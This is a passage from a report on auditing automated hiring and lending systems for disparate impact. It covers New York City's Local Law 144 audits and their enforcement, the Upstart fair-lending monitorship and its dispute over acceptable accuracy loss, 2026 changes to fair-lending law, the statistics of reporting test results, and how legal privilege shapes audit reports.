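An auditor can also change the other groups' ratios by choosing whether a small group serves as the reference. Suppose 50% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants advance, along with 6 of 8 Native Hawaiian applicants. Measured against the Native Hawaiian rate of 75%, the ratio for black applicants is 0.60. If the auditor decides that eight people are too few and uses the white rate instead, the ratio for black applicants becomes 0.90 and the Native Hawaiian ratio is 1.5. Under the rules' definition, no ratio can exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues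 found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, usually because auditors had interpreted the choice of reference group differently.

The highest-rate rule can reveal a disadvantage that nobody expected, such as one affecting men. An auditor could keep the rule and answer the statistical objection by calculating how low the smallest ratio would fall by chance alone. The decision about small groups should be made before anyone sees the results, as should the rest of the criterion.

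Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, always in a breakdown by race or by race and sex together, never by sex alone. Those breakdowns involve more groups and smaller ones, so chance probably accounts for some of the low ratios, and the finding doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. The remaining audits don't show that the other tools are fair either, because so many applicants are missing from the figures.

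### 200 applicants of unknown sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits were missing this data for far more people than they included. The rules require the employer to publish the number of people with missing data, but not how many of them advanced.

Consider an employer with 400 men, 400 women and 200 applicants whose sex it did not record. Of these, 200 men, 172 women and 60 of the unrecorded applicants advanced. An auditor following the rules leaves the 200 out and reports a women's impact ratio of 0.86. The true ratio depends on who they were:

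| Assumption about the 200 | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 200 of 400 | 172 of 400 | 0.86 |
| Half women, with 30% of each sex advancing | 230 of 500 | 202 of 500 | 0.88 |
| All women | 200 of 400 | 232 of 600 | 0.77 |
| The 60 who advanced were men and the other 140 were women | 260 of 460 | 172 of 540 | 0.56 |

The last row is the worst case for women, and it's very unlikely. Even a ratio of 0.77 would require an unusual set of applicants. If the unrecorded men and women advanced at the same 30% rate, at least 175 of the 200 would have to be women for the ratio to fall below 0.8. The evaluator could reasonably tell the legal assessor that the result would probably hold, and attach the table.

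Gerchick and colleagues could not make such a table from the published summaries, because they did not know how the missing applicants had fared. They calculated limits instead. If *s* people in a group of *a* advanced and *x* applicants are unrecorded, the group's selection rate lies between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the missing people belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that none of them advanced, and the upper limit that all of them did. For the women in the example, the limits are 172/600 and 372/600. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.50 gives a ratio between 0.57 and 1.24. If the employer also published that 60 of the 200 missing people had advanced, a reader who assumed that all 200 were women would get a single ratio of 0.77.

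Using this method, which assumes that everyone missing came from one group, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. They consider that assumption unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. These figures show how many of the reassuring ratios depend on the missing people, but they don't estimate how many tools have a real disparity.

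An audit team can often find out why the 200 answers are missing instead of assuming a reason. The applicants may have used a job board whose form didn't ask their sex, or they may have chosen not to answer. If the form didn't ask, the evaluator can check whether applicants from that board differ in other ways. If the applicants chose not to answer, their reasons may be related to their sex, and the legal assessor should be more cautious about relying on the 0.86.

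### One problem or seventeen

DCWP can catch errors that the auditor and the employer have missed. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined how well DCWP had done this between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results. Nobody has ruled on these potential violations, and one company may account for several, but the difference between 1 and 17 is hard to explain by strictness alone.

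The Comptroller traced the difference to procedure. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but had not used it. It also had not consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether a company had broken the law, though it had asked the office for advice when writing the rules. Six months before the Comptroller's report came out, DCWP's commissioner had told the City Council that the agency "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination ..." and had received no new resources to make up for it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

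A reviewer without technical training can check that a summary is online and has a date and a table of ratios, but only someone who knows to ask will find out that the scores came from a random-number function. Some errors can be found with just a calculator, though. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a group's stated selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and successes in the same table.

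DCWP relied mainly on complaints to decide where to look. The Comptroller's staff tested this system by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Mayuga had testified that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. Because most of the test calls never reached the agency, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

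DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which performs hiring audits and sells advice on them. DCWP promised to consult the technology office, review audits more thoroughly, monitor whether employers renew them each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools.

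The agency declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some of them. These refusals weaken its reply, because an agency that relies on a complaint line that loses most complaints would see little evidence of non-compliance, however common it was.

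### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before a City Council hearing on AI in October.

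The audit duty appears unchanged since 2023. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still carried the original law, rule and guidance. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but adds no duties for private employers.

The analytics division could supply the technical review that DCWP lacked. Levine can subpoena records, so the division's staff might be able to recalculate a company's ratios from the applicants' files, including those of applicants whose sex is unknown, instead of relying on the posted summary. For employers that have posted nothing, DCWP would first have to find out who uses these tools and how, a kind of search it declined to do in its reply to the Comptroller.

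## Judging whether a fairer credit model is accurate enough

New York's hiring audits report only a table of impact ratios. Between 2020 and 2024, a team of lawyers, data scientists and statisticians auditing the online lending platform Upstart also examined whether the company could use a fairer model without losing too much accuracy. Disparate-impact law calls such a model a less discriminatory alternative. The team found a promising one, but they and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy it could lose.

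### How the audit began

Upstart's model predicts how borrowers will repay, using information about their education as well as their credit history. Partner banks and investors fund the loans. The law firm Relman Colfax led the audit and published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The first (2021) traces the dispute to an experiment by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group. The center requested quotes from Upstart's website on a $30,000 loan for hypothetical graduates who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

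Upstart replied that its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed while the center was collecting them, and that these changes explained about half of the differences. The center disputed this. Both the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, also objected to how Upstart sorted about 2,700 schools into eight tiers, mainly by incoming students' test scores. More than 95% of historically black colleges fell in the bottom half.

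Upstart stopped using the test scores and grouped schools by their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that the average for schools serving mostly minority students equaled the average for other schools. The audit covered only the revised model, so it can't show whether these changes helped.

### Who set the questions

Upstart and the two groups signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) in December 2020. Under the agreement, Relman Colfax was to determine whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether there were less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". Relman Colfax chose the tests after consulting the parties and had the final say over the reports.

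Upstart paid up to $1.75 million for the work, but the fee could not depend on the findings. The contract also ruled out attorney-client privilege, so Relman Colfax was not acting as Upstart's own counsel. In return, the public reports could not give Upstart's specific results on any test, and the parties agreed to avoid, as far as possible, suggesting that Upstart was legally liable.

Upstart promised to adopt the recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. The two groups promised not to sue over the platform unless Upstart refused to adopt one. Nobody could go to court to make Upstart adopt a recommendation.

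The contract did not define "maintain". A lawyer could take it to mean that an alternative model must remain good enough for the business, while an engineer could take it to mean that accuracy must not measurably drop. The parties therefore started without an agreed standard for whether an alternative was accurate enough, and they later disagreed about this.

Relman Colfax hired Sentrana, a machine-learning firm, and Bernard Siskin of the statistical consultancy BLDS. The reports attribute the work of all three to "the Monitor", so a reader usually can't tell whether the lawyers or the technical evaluators made a particular choice.

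### Measuring the disparities

Upstart's AI model predicted each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early. Software then turned the predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart rejected the applicant if that rate exceeded every eligible lender's maximum.

For the second report, published in November 2021, Relman Colfax used data on applicants from the first quarter of that year. The team removed people who did not meet any partner bank's minimum requirements, since Upstart's model had not assessed them. It also assigned everyone the same loan amount and term, so that differences in their requests would not affect the comparison.

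Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know applicants' race, so the team estimated it from surname and neighbourhood, a technique that New York's rules forbid in hiring audits. An applicant with an equal estimated chance of being black or white counted as half a person in each group. This avoids forcing uncertain cases into one category but doesn't remove the uncertainty. The team left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

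Next, the team divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group (for black applicants, non-Hispanic white applicants). It searched for alternatives only if the gap was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90. One reason Relman Colfax gave for using a stricter threshold than four-fifths was that a modeller can change an automated credit model and measure the effect fairly precisely, which is harder with most hiring tests.

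A threshold also prevents a trivial harm to one group from ruling out a model that greatly benefits another. In Relman Colfax's example, an alternative model raises the ratio for black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

Only black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. Women had a smaller disadvantage, and the differences in interest rates were all below the team's threshold for pricing. These results depend partly on the team's choice of example lender, which had the most permissive maximum interest rate. A stricter lender might reject more people and show a larger gap in approvals. The team found no evidence that any variable stood in for race or national origin, but it could not test the combinations of variables that the model forms internally.

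In the second report, Relman Colfax stated that it was not drawing any legal conclusion about whether Upstart complied with discrimination law. A ratio below 0.90 required the team to look for alternatives but did not establish a violation. The team also did not test whether Upstart could prove a business need for its model. In the third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax explained that this question was outside its scope and that it had assumed Upstart could.

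### Searching for a fairer model

An older way to find a fairer credit model is to drop or replace a variable and test the result. Upstart's model had too many interacting variables for that to work well, so the team automated the search. It built a copy of the model and used optimisation software to try many combinations of variables and adjust the settings that control how the model learns. The team measured each candidate's accuracy and the disparities it produced.

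To be recommended, a candidate model had to reduce the disparity for black applicants without creating a significant new disparity for another group, significantly worsening an existing one, or becoming much less accurate for a particular group. It also had to pass ordinary checks on model quality, and it could not perform "meaningfully worse" than the current model. The team declined to put a number on that last condition in its second report, but did so in the third, in September 2022, alongside the candidates' results. Nothing suggests that the team chose the number to favour a particular candidate, but Upstart had not agreed to it in advance.

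The team discussed two candidates in detail:

| Compared with Upstart's current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Partners' expected profit | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The points come from Upstart's own measure of error, which covers both default and early repayment. Relman Colfax kept the definition and the current model's score confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether 4.8 points is a large or small share of the total.

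All the candidates shared a weakness with the current model. The team could train and test them only on people Upstart had already lent to. If Upstart had wrongly rejected many reliable borrowers, the data would not show it.

### Upstart changed its model first

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the team finished its analysis, so Model 2 became an alternative to an outdated model. The team had not yet checked whether Model 2 was less accurate for some groups. It recommended that Upstart apply the search method to its new model and to later updates.

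Companies have good reasons to update credit models, and the contract didn't require Upstart to wait. But Upstart's duty to adopt recommendations began only when the team made one, and the team never recommended a specific model. The main tests used applicants from early 2021, and the report on those tests appeared about 18 months later. The safeguards for Upstart's confidential data contributed to the delay. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes them as cumbersome and says that a company or regulator could do similar tests much faster in private.

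An audit contract could require the company to keep the old model available and give notice of updates. It could also require the company to search for fairer alternatives before releasing each update. Upstart adopted a version of this and improved the disparate-impact tests it runs before every update. The search is then timely, but the company's own staff run it.

### The case against exact equality

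The monitor's argument starts from how Upstart tested its model. Upstart divided its past borrowers into equal parts, trained the model on all but one part and measured the error on the part left out. It repeated this until it had left out every part once, then averaged the errors. The monitor calculated that with five parts, this average had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the test with different borrowers, the new average would have about a 68% chance of being within 10 points of the original and a 95% chance of being within 20.

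The monitor argued that when Upstart released the model, it accepted that the model's performance might fall anywhere in that range. It concluded that an alternative whose average error was within the range should also serve the business. The monitor used the narrower range of 10 points because the wider one was harder to defend. Model 2 fell within the narrower range, but Model 4 did not.

The monitor's legal argument was that the law did not demand identical performance. Under the official interpretation of the federal lending rules at the time, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Courts have used various phrases, including "equally effective", which one court read as comparable, not identical. The monitor also cited employment cases in which courts allowed employers to treat nearly equal test scores as the same.

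The monitor then checked whether small differences in error persist. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of the five subsets. This result supports the monitor's claim, but it covers only one quarter, and the team had used later data to choose which variables to omit from the alternative. In a separate test, Model 2 was essentially as good as the current model at predicting default alone, which suggests that most of its extra error came from predicting early repayment.

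Requiring exact equality would also have been impractical. A company builds its current model to do as well as possible on its chosen measure, so an alternative designed partly to reduce disparities will usually do slightly worse on that measure. If any loss disqualifies an alternative, a company could search every month and rarely adopt one. Relman Colfax warned that even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing".

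### Upstart's case

Upstart answered that its business depends on accuracy more than a traditional bank's does. It sells predictions to lenders and investors, who can take their money elsewhere if loans perform worse than expected. A bank may be able to tolerate a 5% deterioration in a model, as some do, because it has other sources of income and its customers have other reasons to stay. Upstart argued that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy too much.

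The monitor's estimates partly supported this argument. If the current model's predictions were correct, Model 2 would reduce the partners' expected profit by 3.6%. Upstart would collect more fees at first, because more people would accept loans, but it could lose funding later if investors were disappointed. Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might treat the loss of profit as evidence that Model 2 did not meet Upstart's needs as well as the current model did. But it cautioned that the estimate assumed the current model was right about everybody, while the team's tests suggested that the model overpredicted default. It also noted that the estimate left out the profit from reliable borrowers whom the current model rejects.

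Upstart also objected to the monitor's statistics. It accepted that estimates of accuracy are uncertain, but it measured the uncertainty in the difference between two models tested on the same borrowers. For example, suppose the current model's errors on five groups of borrowers are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 points, and the alternative's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The alternative is 5 points worse for every group. But the current model's average error has a standard error of about 7 points, because some groups are harder to predict than others, so the monitor's rule would treat the two models as comparable.

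Upstart had the better method for testing whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's range mostly reflects differences between groups of borrowers that affect both models. The range also shrinks as testing increases, which makes it a poor measure of what a business needs. With the 15 or more comparisons that Upstart normally ran, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points, although it thought this was probably too narrow. Model 2, at 4.8, would still have passed.

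Upstart's method has the opposite weakness, because with enough data it can detect a loss of accuracy too small for any investor to notice. Upstart usually required an improvement of at least 1 point before updating its model, so it did treat some differences as unimportant. The monitor's tests on later loans and on default alone were more relevant to whether a loss of 4.8 points would matter, but they were limited and did not persuade Upstart.

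The audit ended in March 2024 with this disagreement unresolved. Upstart had adopted most of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the monitor's rule for accuracy. It had also developed a more powerful search technique but, because of the cost, planned to use it for reducing disparities only when a ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart maintained that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax had not verified this. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might prefer Upstart's standard, or might require an alternative with a larger loss of accuracy than Relman Colfax had recommended.

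### An accuracy loss of 0.003

A simpler invented case separates the statistical question from the others. A lender's current model has an accuracy score of 0.800 and a fairer alternative scores 0.797, a loss of 0.003. The evaluator tests both models on the same borrowers and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the loss, from −0.001 to 0.007. The alternative might therefore be slightly more accurate than the current model, or up to 0.007 worse.

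Whether the alternative passes depends on which of three plausible criteria is used. It fails if the scores must be exactly equal, because its score is lower. It passes if there must be no statistically significant difference, because the interval includes zero. If a loss of at most 0.005 is allowed, the case is unproven, because the interval extends past 0.005.

Suppose the evaluator obtains nine times as many loans and the estimated loss is still 0.003. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the new interval is a third as wide and runs from about 0.0017 to 0.0043.

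| Pass criterion | Original data | Nine times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| No loss in the score | Reject | Reject |
| No statistically significant loss | Accept | Reject |
| Loss of at most 0.005 | Unproven | Accept |

Under the second rule, better evidence turned an acceptance into a rejection, even though the estimated loss stayed the same. A lender that wanted to keep its model would therefore have a reason to collect more data, and a critic would have a reason to stop early. Under the third rule, supporters of the alternative benefit from more data as long as the true loss is below the limit.

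The evaluator can estimate the loss of accuracy, calculate the interval and work out how much data would show whether the loss is within the 0.005 limit, but can't derive the limit itself from statistics. The lender's finance staff might estimate that each 0.001 of accuracy is worth $100,000 a year, so the limit allows a cost of $500,000 a year. That leaves the commercial question of whether investors would accept that cost and the legal question of whether the lender may refuse to bear it.

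Someone also has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In a lawsuit, the person challenging the model normally has to show that a suitable alternative exists, so the lender would keep its model. An audit contract could instead require the lender to adopt the alternative unless it shows that the loss exceeds the limit. The choice of 95% is also partly legal, because it determines how much risk of a wrong answer the parties will accept. If Upstart and its critics had written a limit on the loss into their contract, perhaps in terms of investors' profit, they could have had this argument before any model depended on the answer.

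### Equal approval rates can hide different mistakes

Both sides in the Upstart dispute measured fairness mainly by outcomes such as approval rates. In *Modernizing Fair Lending* (2024), Spencer Caro, Talia Gillis and Scott Nelson argue that equal outcomes are too narrow a measure, because two models can approve the same share of a group and still treat its members very differently.

Imagine 100 black applicants, of whom 70 would repay a loan. Two models each approve 60 of the 100, so they have the same approval rate and the same impact ratio. Of the people approved, 54 repay under the first model and 45 under the second. The first model therefore turns away 16 reliable borrowers, and the second turns away 25. The second also lends to 15 people who default, compared with 6 under the first, and a default can damage a borrower's credit for years.

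Upstart tested separately for one such error, which was whether its model overestimated the risk of default for a protected group compared with its comparison group. The monitor, Relman Colfax, also considered whether its alternative models would harm borrowers by approving loans they could not repay. Model 4 would have rejected fewer people who would repay, but it would also have approved more people likely to default, which the monitor counted as a further reason not to recommend it.

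A wider measure makes the legal assessor's work harder. An approval ratio fits the first step of a disparate-impact claim fairly well, but the law has no comparable rule of thumb for how many wrongly rejected borrowers equal one harmful loan. The evaluator could still report both kinds of error for each group, so that the assessor can see what harm a better approval ratio would cause, and to whom.

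### Credit discrimination law in late 2026

The federal government has since rejected disparate-impact liability, the doctrine behind the dispute. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers personal loans like those on Upstart's platform. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test", the regulatory basis for disparate-impact claims, and states that the act does not recognise such liability. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* called this a retreat from nearly 50 years of enforcement. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that in August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

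The rule took effect on July 21. An assessor repeating the Upstart audit today could no longer rely on the official interpretation that Relman Colfax quoted for its standard of comparable performance. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one as another way to help underserved applicants, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

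The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered it unclear whether courts would accept the CFPB's interpretation of the act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The plaintiffs' lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, one of the parties to the Upstart contract.

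Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law. The CFPB can't change this with a rule about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that used one model for both personal and home-equity loans could therefore face a claim over the home-equity loans even if courts accept the CFPB's view on the personal loans.

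Several states are taking the opposite approach to the federal agencies. Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association regards them as the most aggressive in the country and is suing to stop them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). It argues that the rules force lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Office of Legal Counsel has made much the same objection to disparate-impact rules in hiring.

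A 2025 settlement in Massachusetts suggests what a state regulator can demand. The student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million after the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that it had failed to test its AI lending models for disparate impact. Campbell also objected to a variable that, like Upstart's tiers, made an applicant's assessment depend partly on where they had studied. It used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants.

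Under the settlement, Earnest must have a written system for governing its AI models, with fair-lending tests and risk assessments, and must report to the attorney general on its compliance.

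## Reporting the results and their limits

Most people who act on an audit never see the testing. In the résumé audit, the employer's lawyer might get a two-page memo and the board a single slide, while applicants get whatever the employer posts online. Each shorter version has to leave something out, and a result usually looks stronger without its qualifications.

### What a usable result contains

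Suppose the evaluator runs the paired-résumé check for career breaks on 300 applications, drawn at random from those that mention a break. The evaluator pairs each application with a copy that shows continuous employment instead of the break, and finds no failures, meaning no cases where the software advances the copy but rejects the original.

"300 tests, no failures" is accurate, but a reader who knows nothing else about the tests could misread it in several ways:

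| | What the report should state | What a reader might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Version 4.2, at the employer's own settings, in March 2026 | The result covers whatever version is in use now |
| Population | The 6,000 applications for warehouse jobs in 2025 that mentioned a break of a year or more | The result covers every job and every applicant |
| Uncertainty | The failure rate could be as high as about 1% | The failure rate is zero |
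| Not tested | Shorter breaks, other jobs, recruiters' decisions, and the overall selection rates of women and men | The auditor checked for discrimination in general |
| Out of date when | The vendor updates the model, or the employer changes the cut-off score or uses the software for other jobs | The result is permanent |

The lawyer most needs to know which population the test covered and which questions it left out, because these determine which legal claims the result is relevant to. The board doesn't need the statistics, but it does need to know what they mean in practice: the software might wrongly reject up to about 60 of the 6,000 applicants. It also needs to know which changes require a new test. A nurse who reads the posted summary should be able to see that nobody tested the software on nursing jobs.

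People easily forget that a result can expire, because the report still looks correct afterwards. Upstart's update, for example, made the monitor's analysis out of date before the monitor had finished it.

### From "no failures" to "the system complies"

The 1% in the table comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

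(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 trials produce no failures, the evaluator reports an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. For large samples with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 trials without a failure.

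A clean run is quite likely at failure rates that an employer might care about:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials | Expected wrongful rejections among 6,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 30 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 60 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 120 |

Suppose the evaluator writes, "We observed no failures in 300 trials," and the legal assessor writes in a memo, "The software does not fail on career breaks." The assessor has dropped the sample size and turned an observation about 300 applications into a claim about every application. The board's slide then reads, "The software complies with discrimination law."

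The claim on the slide also differs from what the evaluator tested. The software could treat the two résumés in every pair identically and still advance far fewer women than men for another reason, such as a preference for applicants who list certain sports. A failure would not by itself have proved a violation, either. The evaluator can make the first misreading less likely by starting with the limit instead of the zero: "The failure rate is probably below 1 in 100 for applications like these."

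Even that sentence is justified only if the 300 applications are a representative sample. Suppose the software fails on half of all applications with breaks longer than five years, and these make up a tenth of the population. The overall failure rate is then 5%, and a random sample of 300 would contain no failures only about once in 5 million attempts. But an evaluator who writes 300 test résumés, all with breaks of a year or two, could easily find no failures. The formula would then give a limit of 1%, although the true failure rate is 5%.

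The trials also need to be independent. If the evaluator makes the 300 résumés by changing the names on three templates, the software may in effect face only three different cases. Three clean trials would give an upper limit of 63%, even if someone had drawn the templates at random. Similarly, if the vendor updates the software after trial 150, only the last 150 trials apply to the new version, and the limit rises to about 2%.

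Hand-picked cases are still useful for finding failures. An evaluator who tries very long breaks may find a failure in an hour that a random sample would reveal only after many trials. It is encouraging if the software passes these difficult cases, but the evaluator can't calculate a failure rate from them.

### Why companies commission audits through lawyers

A company that doesn't want outsiders to read the full results of an audit can sometimes withhold the technical work by commissioning the audit through a lawyer. In the United States, two legal protections may apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those with a technical consultant whom the lawyer needs in order to advise. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. In *How Privilege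 Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how both protections apply in cybersecurity, where lawyers routinely direct the technical investigation after a break-in.

Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A rejected applicant who sues could still demand the employer's hiring records and pay another statistician to calculate the impact ratio, but might never see the first statistician's analysis.

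The main argument for privilege is that it encourages candour. An evaluator who expects an opponent to read every draft will write cautiously, and an employer that expects a bad ratio to become evidence may decide not to calculate one. Confidentiality lets the employer test the software, find a problem and compare fixes before anyone is harmed. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that a company needs candour to improve its security, but that a frank assessment could become "a roadmap for plaintiffs".

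Putting a lawyer in charge of an investigation does not guarantee that the report will be protected from disclosure. In 2019, the bank Capital One discovered the theft of 100 million customers' personal data. Its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant and received the report first. A federal court still ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that it commissioned such a report only because of litigation. The court noted that Mandiant already had a contract with the bank before the theft, and that dozens of technical employees had received the report.

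Routine audits get even less protection. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits done in 2013 and 2014, before its data breach. The court called them normal business functions and held that supervision by lawyers did not make them privileged. The restaurant chain Arby's had more success with a consultant its lawyer had hired solely to help assess whether the company met the card industry's security standard. An employer's annual check of its hiring software probably resembles Premera's audits. A single test that a lawyer orders to advise on a possible Title VII violation is closer to the Arby's case.

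These rules can also discourage a company from using the expert who knows its systems best. Some courts are more willing to protect an investigation if the company hires a new consultant for it. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) calls this a "Catch-22", since good security practice favours a consultant who already understands the company's technology. An employer facing a discrimination complaint could have the same dilemma about rehiring the statistician from its last audit.

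### Missing reports in cybersecurity

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer said that about 75% of investigations ended in a written report before the Capital One decision, and at most 25% did afterwards.

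When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped shape it. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether the report could describe a server as vulnerable. Several lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, a plaintiff could use the other six as evidence of negligence.

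Lawyers were more willing to request a report when the client's security had been good, so the written record tended to leave out the cases companies could learn the most from. They also restricted who could hear the findings. Employees with the most technical knowledge often had to leave a call once they had answered the investigators' questions. Insurers almost never received written findings, and lawyers commonly refused requests from outside auditors.

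Many lawyers thought that a spoken briefing gave clients enough guidance. Investigators disagreed, partly because staff leave and some advice is too detailed to remember. One cited a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Without a written report, a company's technical staff also had trouble persuading managers to pay for improvements, because they couldn't show that an outside expert had recommended them.

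The lawyers had some good reasons for caution. Early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the attack had begun before that computer was compromised. Lawyers also suspected some security firms of exaggerating problems to sell more services. Correcting an unsupported claim improves a report, but an outsider who sees only the final text can't tell a correction from a deletion that protects the client.

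Schwarcz and colleagues did not record the interviews, but one of them took notes each time and they later asked participants to check a summary. They did not interview in-house lawyers, and they acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. The consistency among the 23 lawyers is still striking, because they were describing their own conduct and had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

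### How much of this applies to AI audits

Most of those findings concern investigations after a breach, when a company may already expect a lawsuit. An AI audit usually takes place before anyone has complained, so it is more like a security check before a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues found limited evidence that worries about confidentiality changed what companies did in those earlier checks. Most interviewees thought the benefits of finding weaknesses early far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would use the findings.

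Several lawyers said that part of their job before a breach was to prevent assessments that made the client look bad. One told a security team to leave a particularly bad report "in draft form". Another said that the most negative reports never reached the client. A lawyer who commissioned a test for a hiring audit could similarly decide that the employer should not have a written copy of the findings.

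Employers may have a stronger motive to do this than companies with weak security. A security weakness usually becomes expensive only if an attacker exploits it, and one lawyer thought an assessment was very unlikely to identify the weakness behind a later breach. A low impact ratio is direct evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact claim, even if nothing else goes wrong.

AI auditors can often repeat a lost test if the employer has kept the records and the old version of the software, whereas evidence of a break-in may disappear within hours. But one lawyer said of the forensic investigators, "when we say jump, [the cybersecurity firms] say 'how high?'", and an AI evaluator who depends on a few law firms for work would be under the same commercial pressure.

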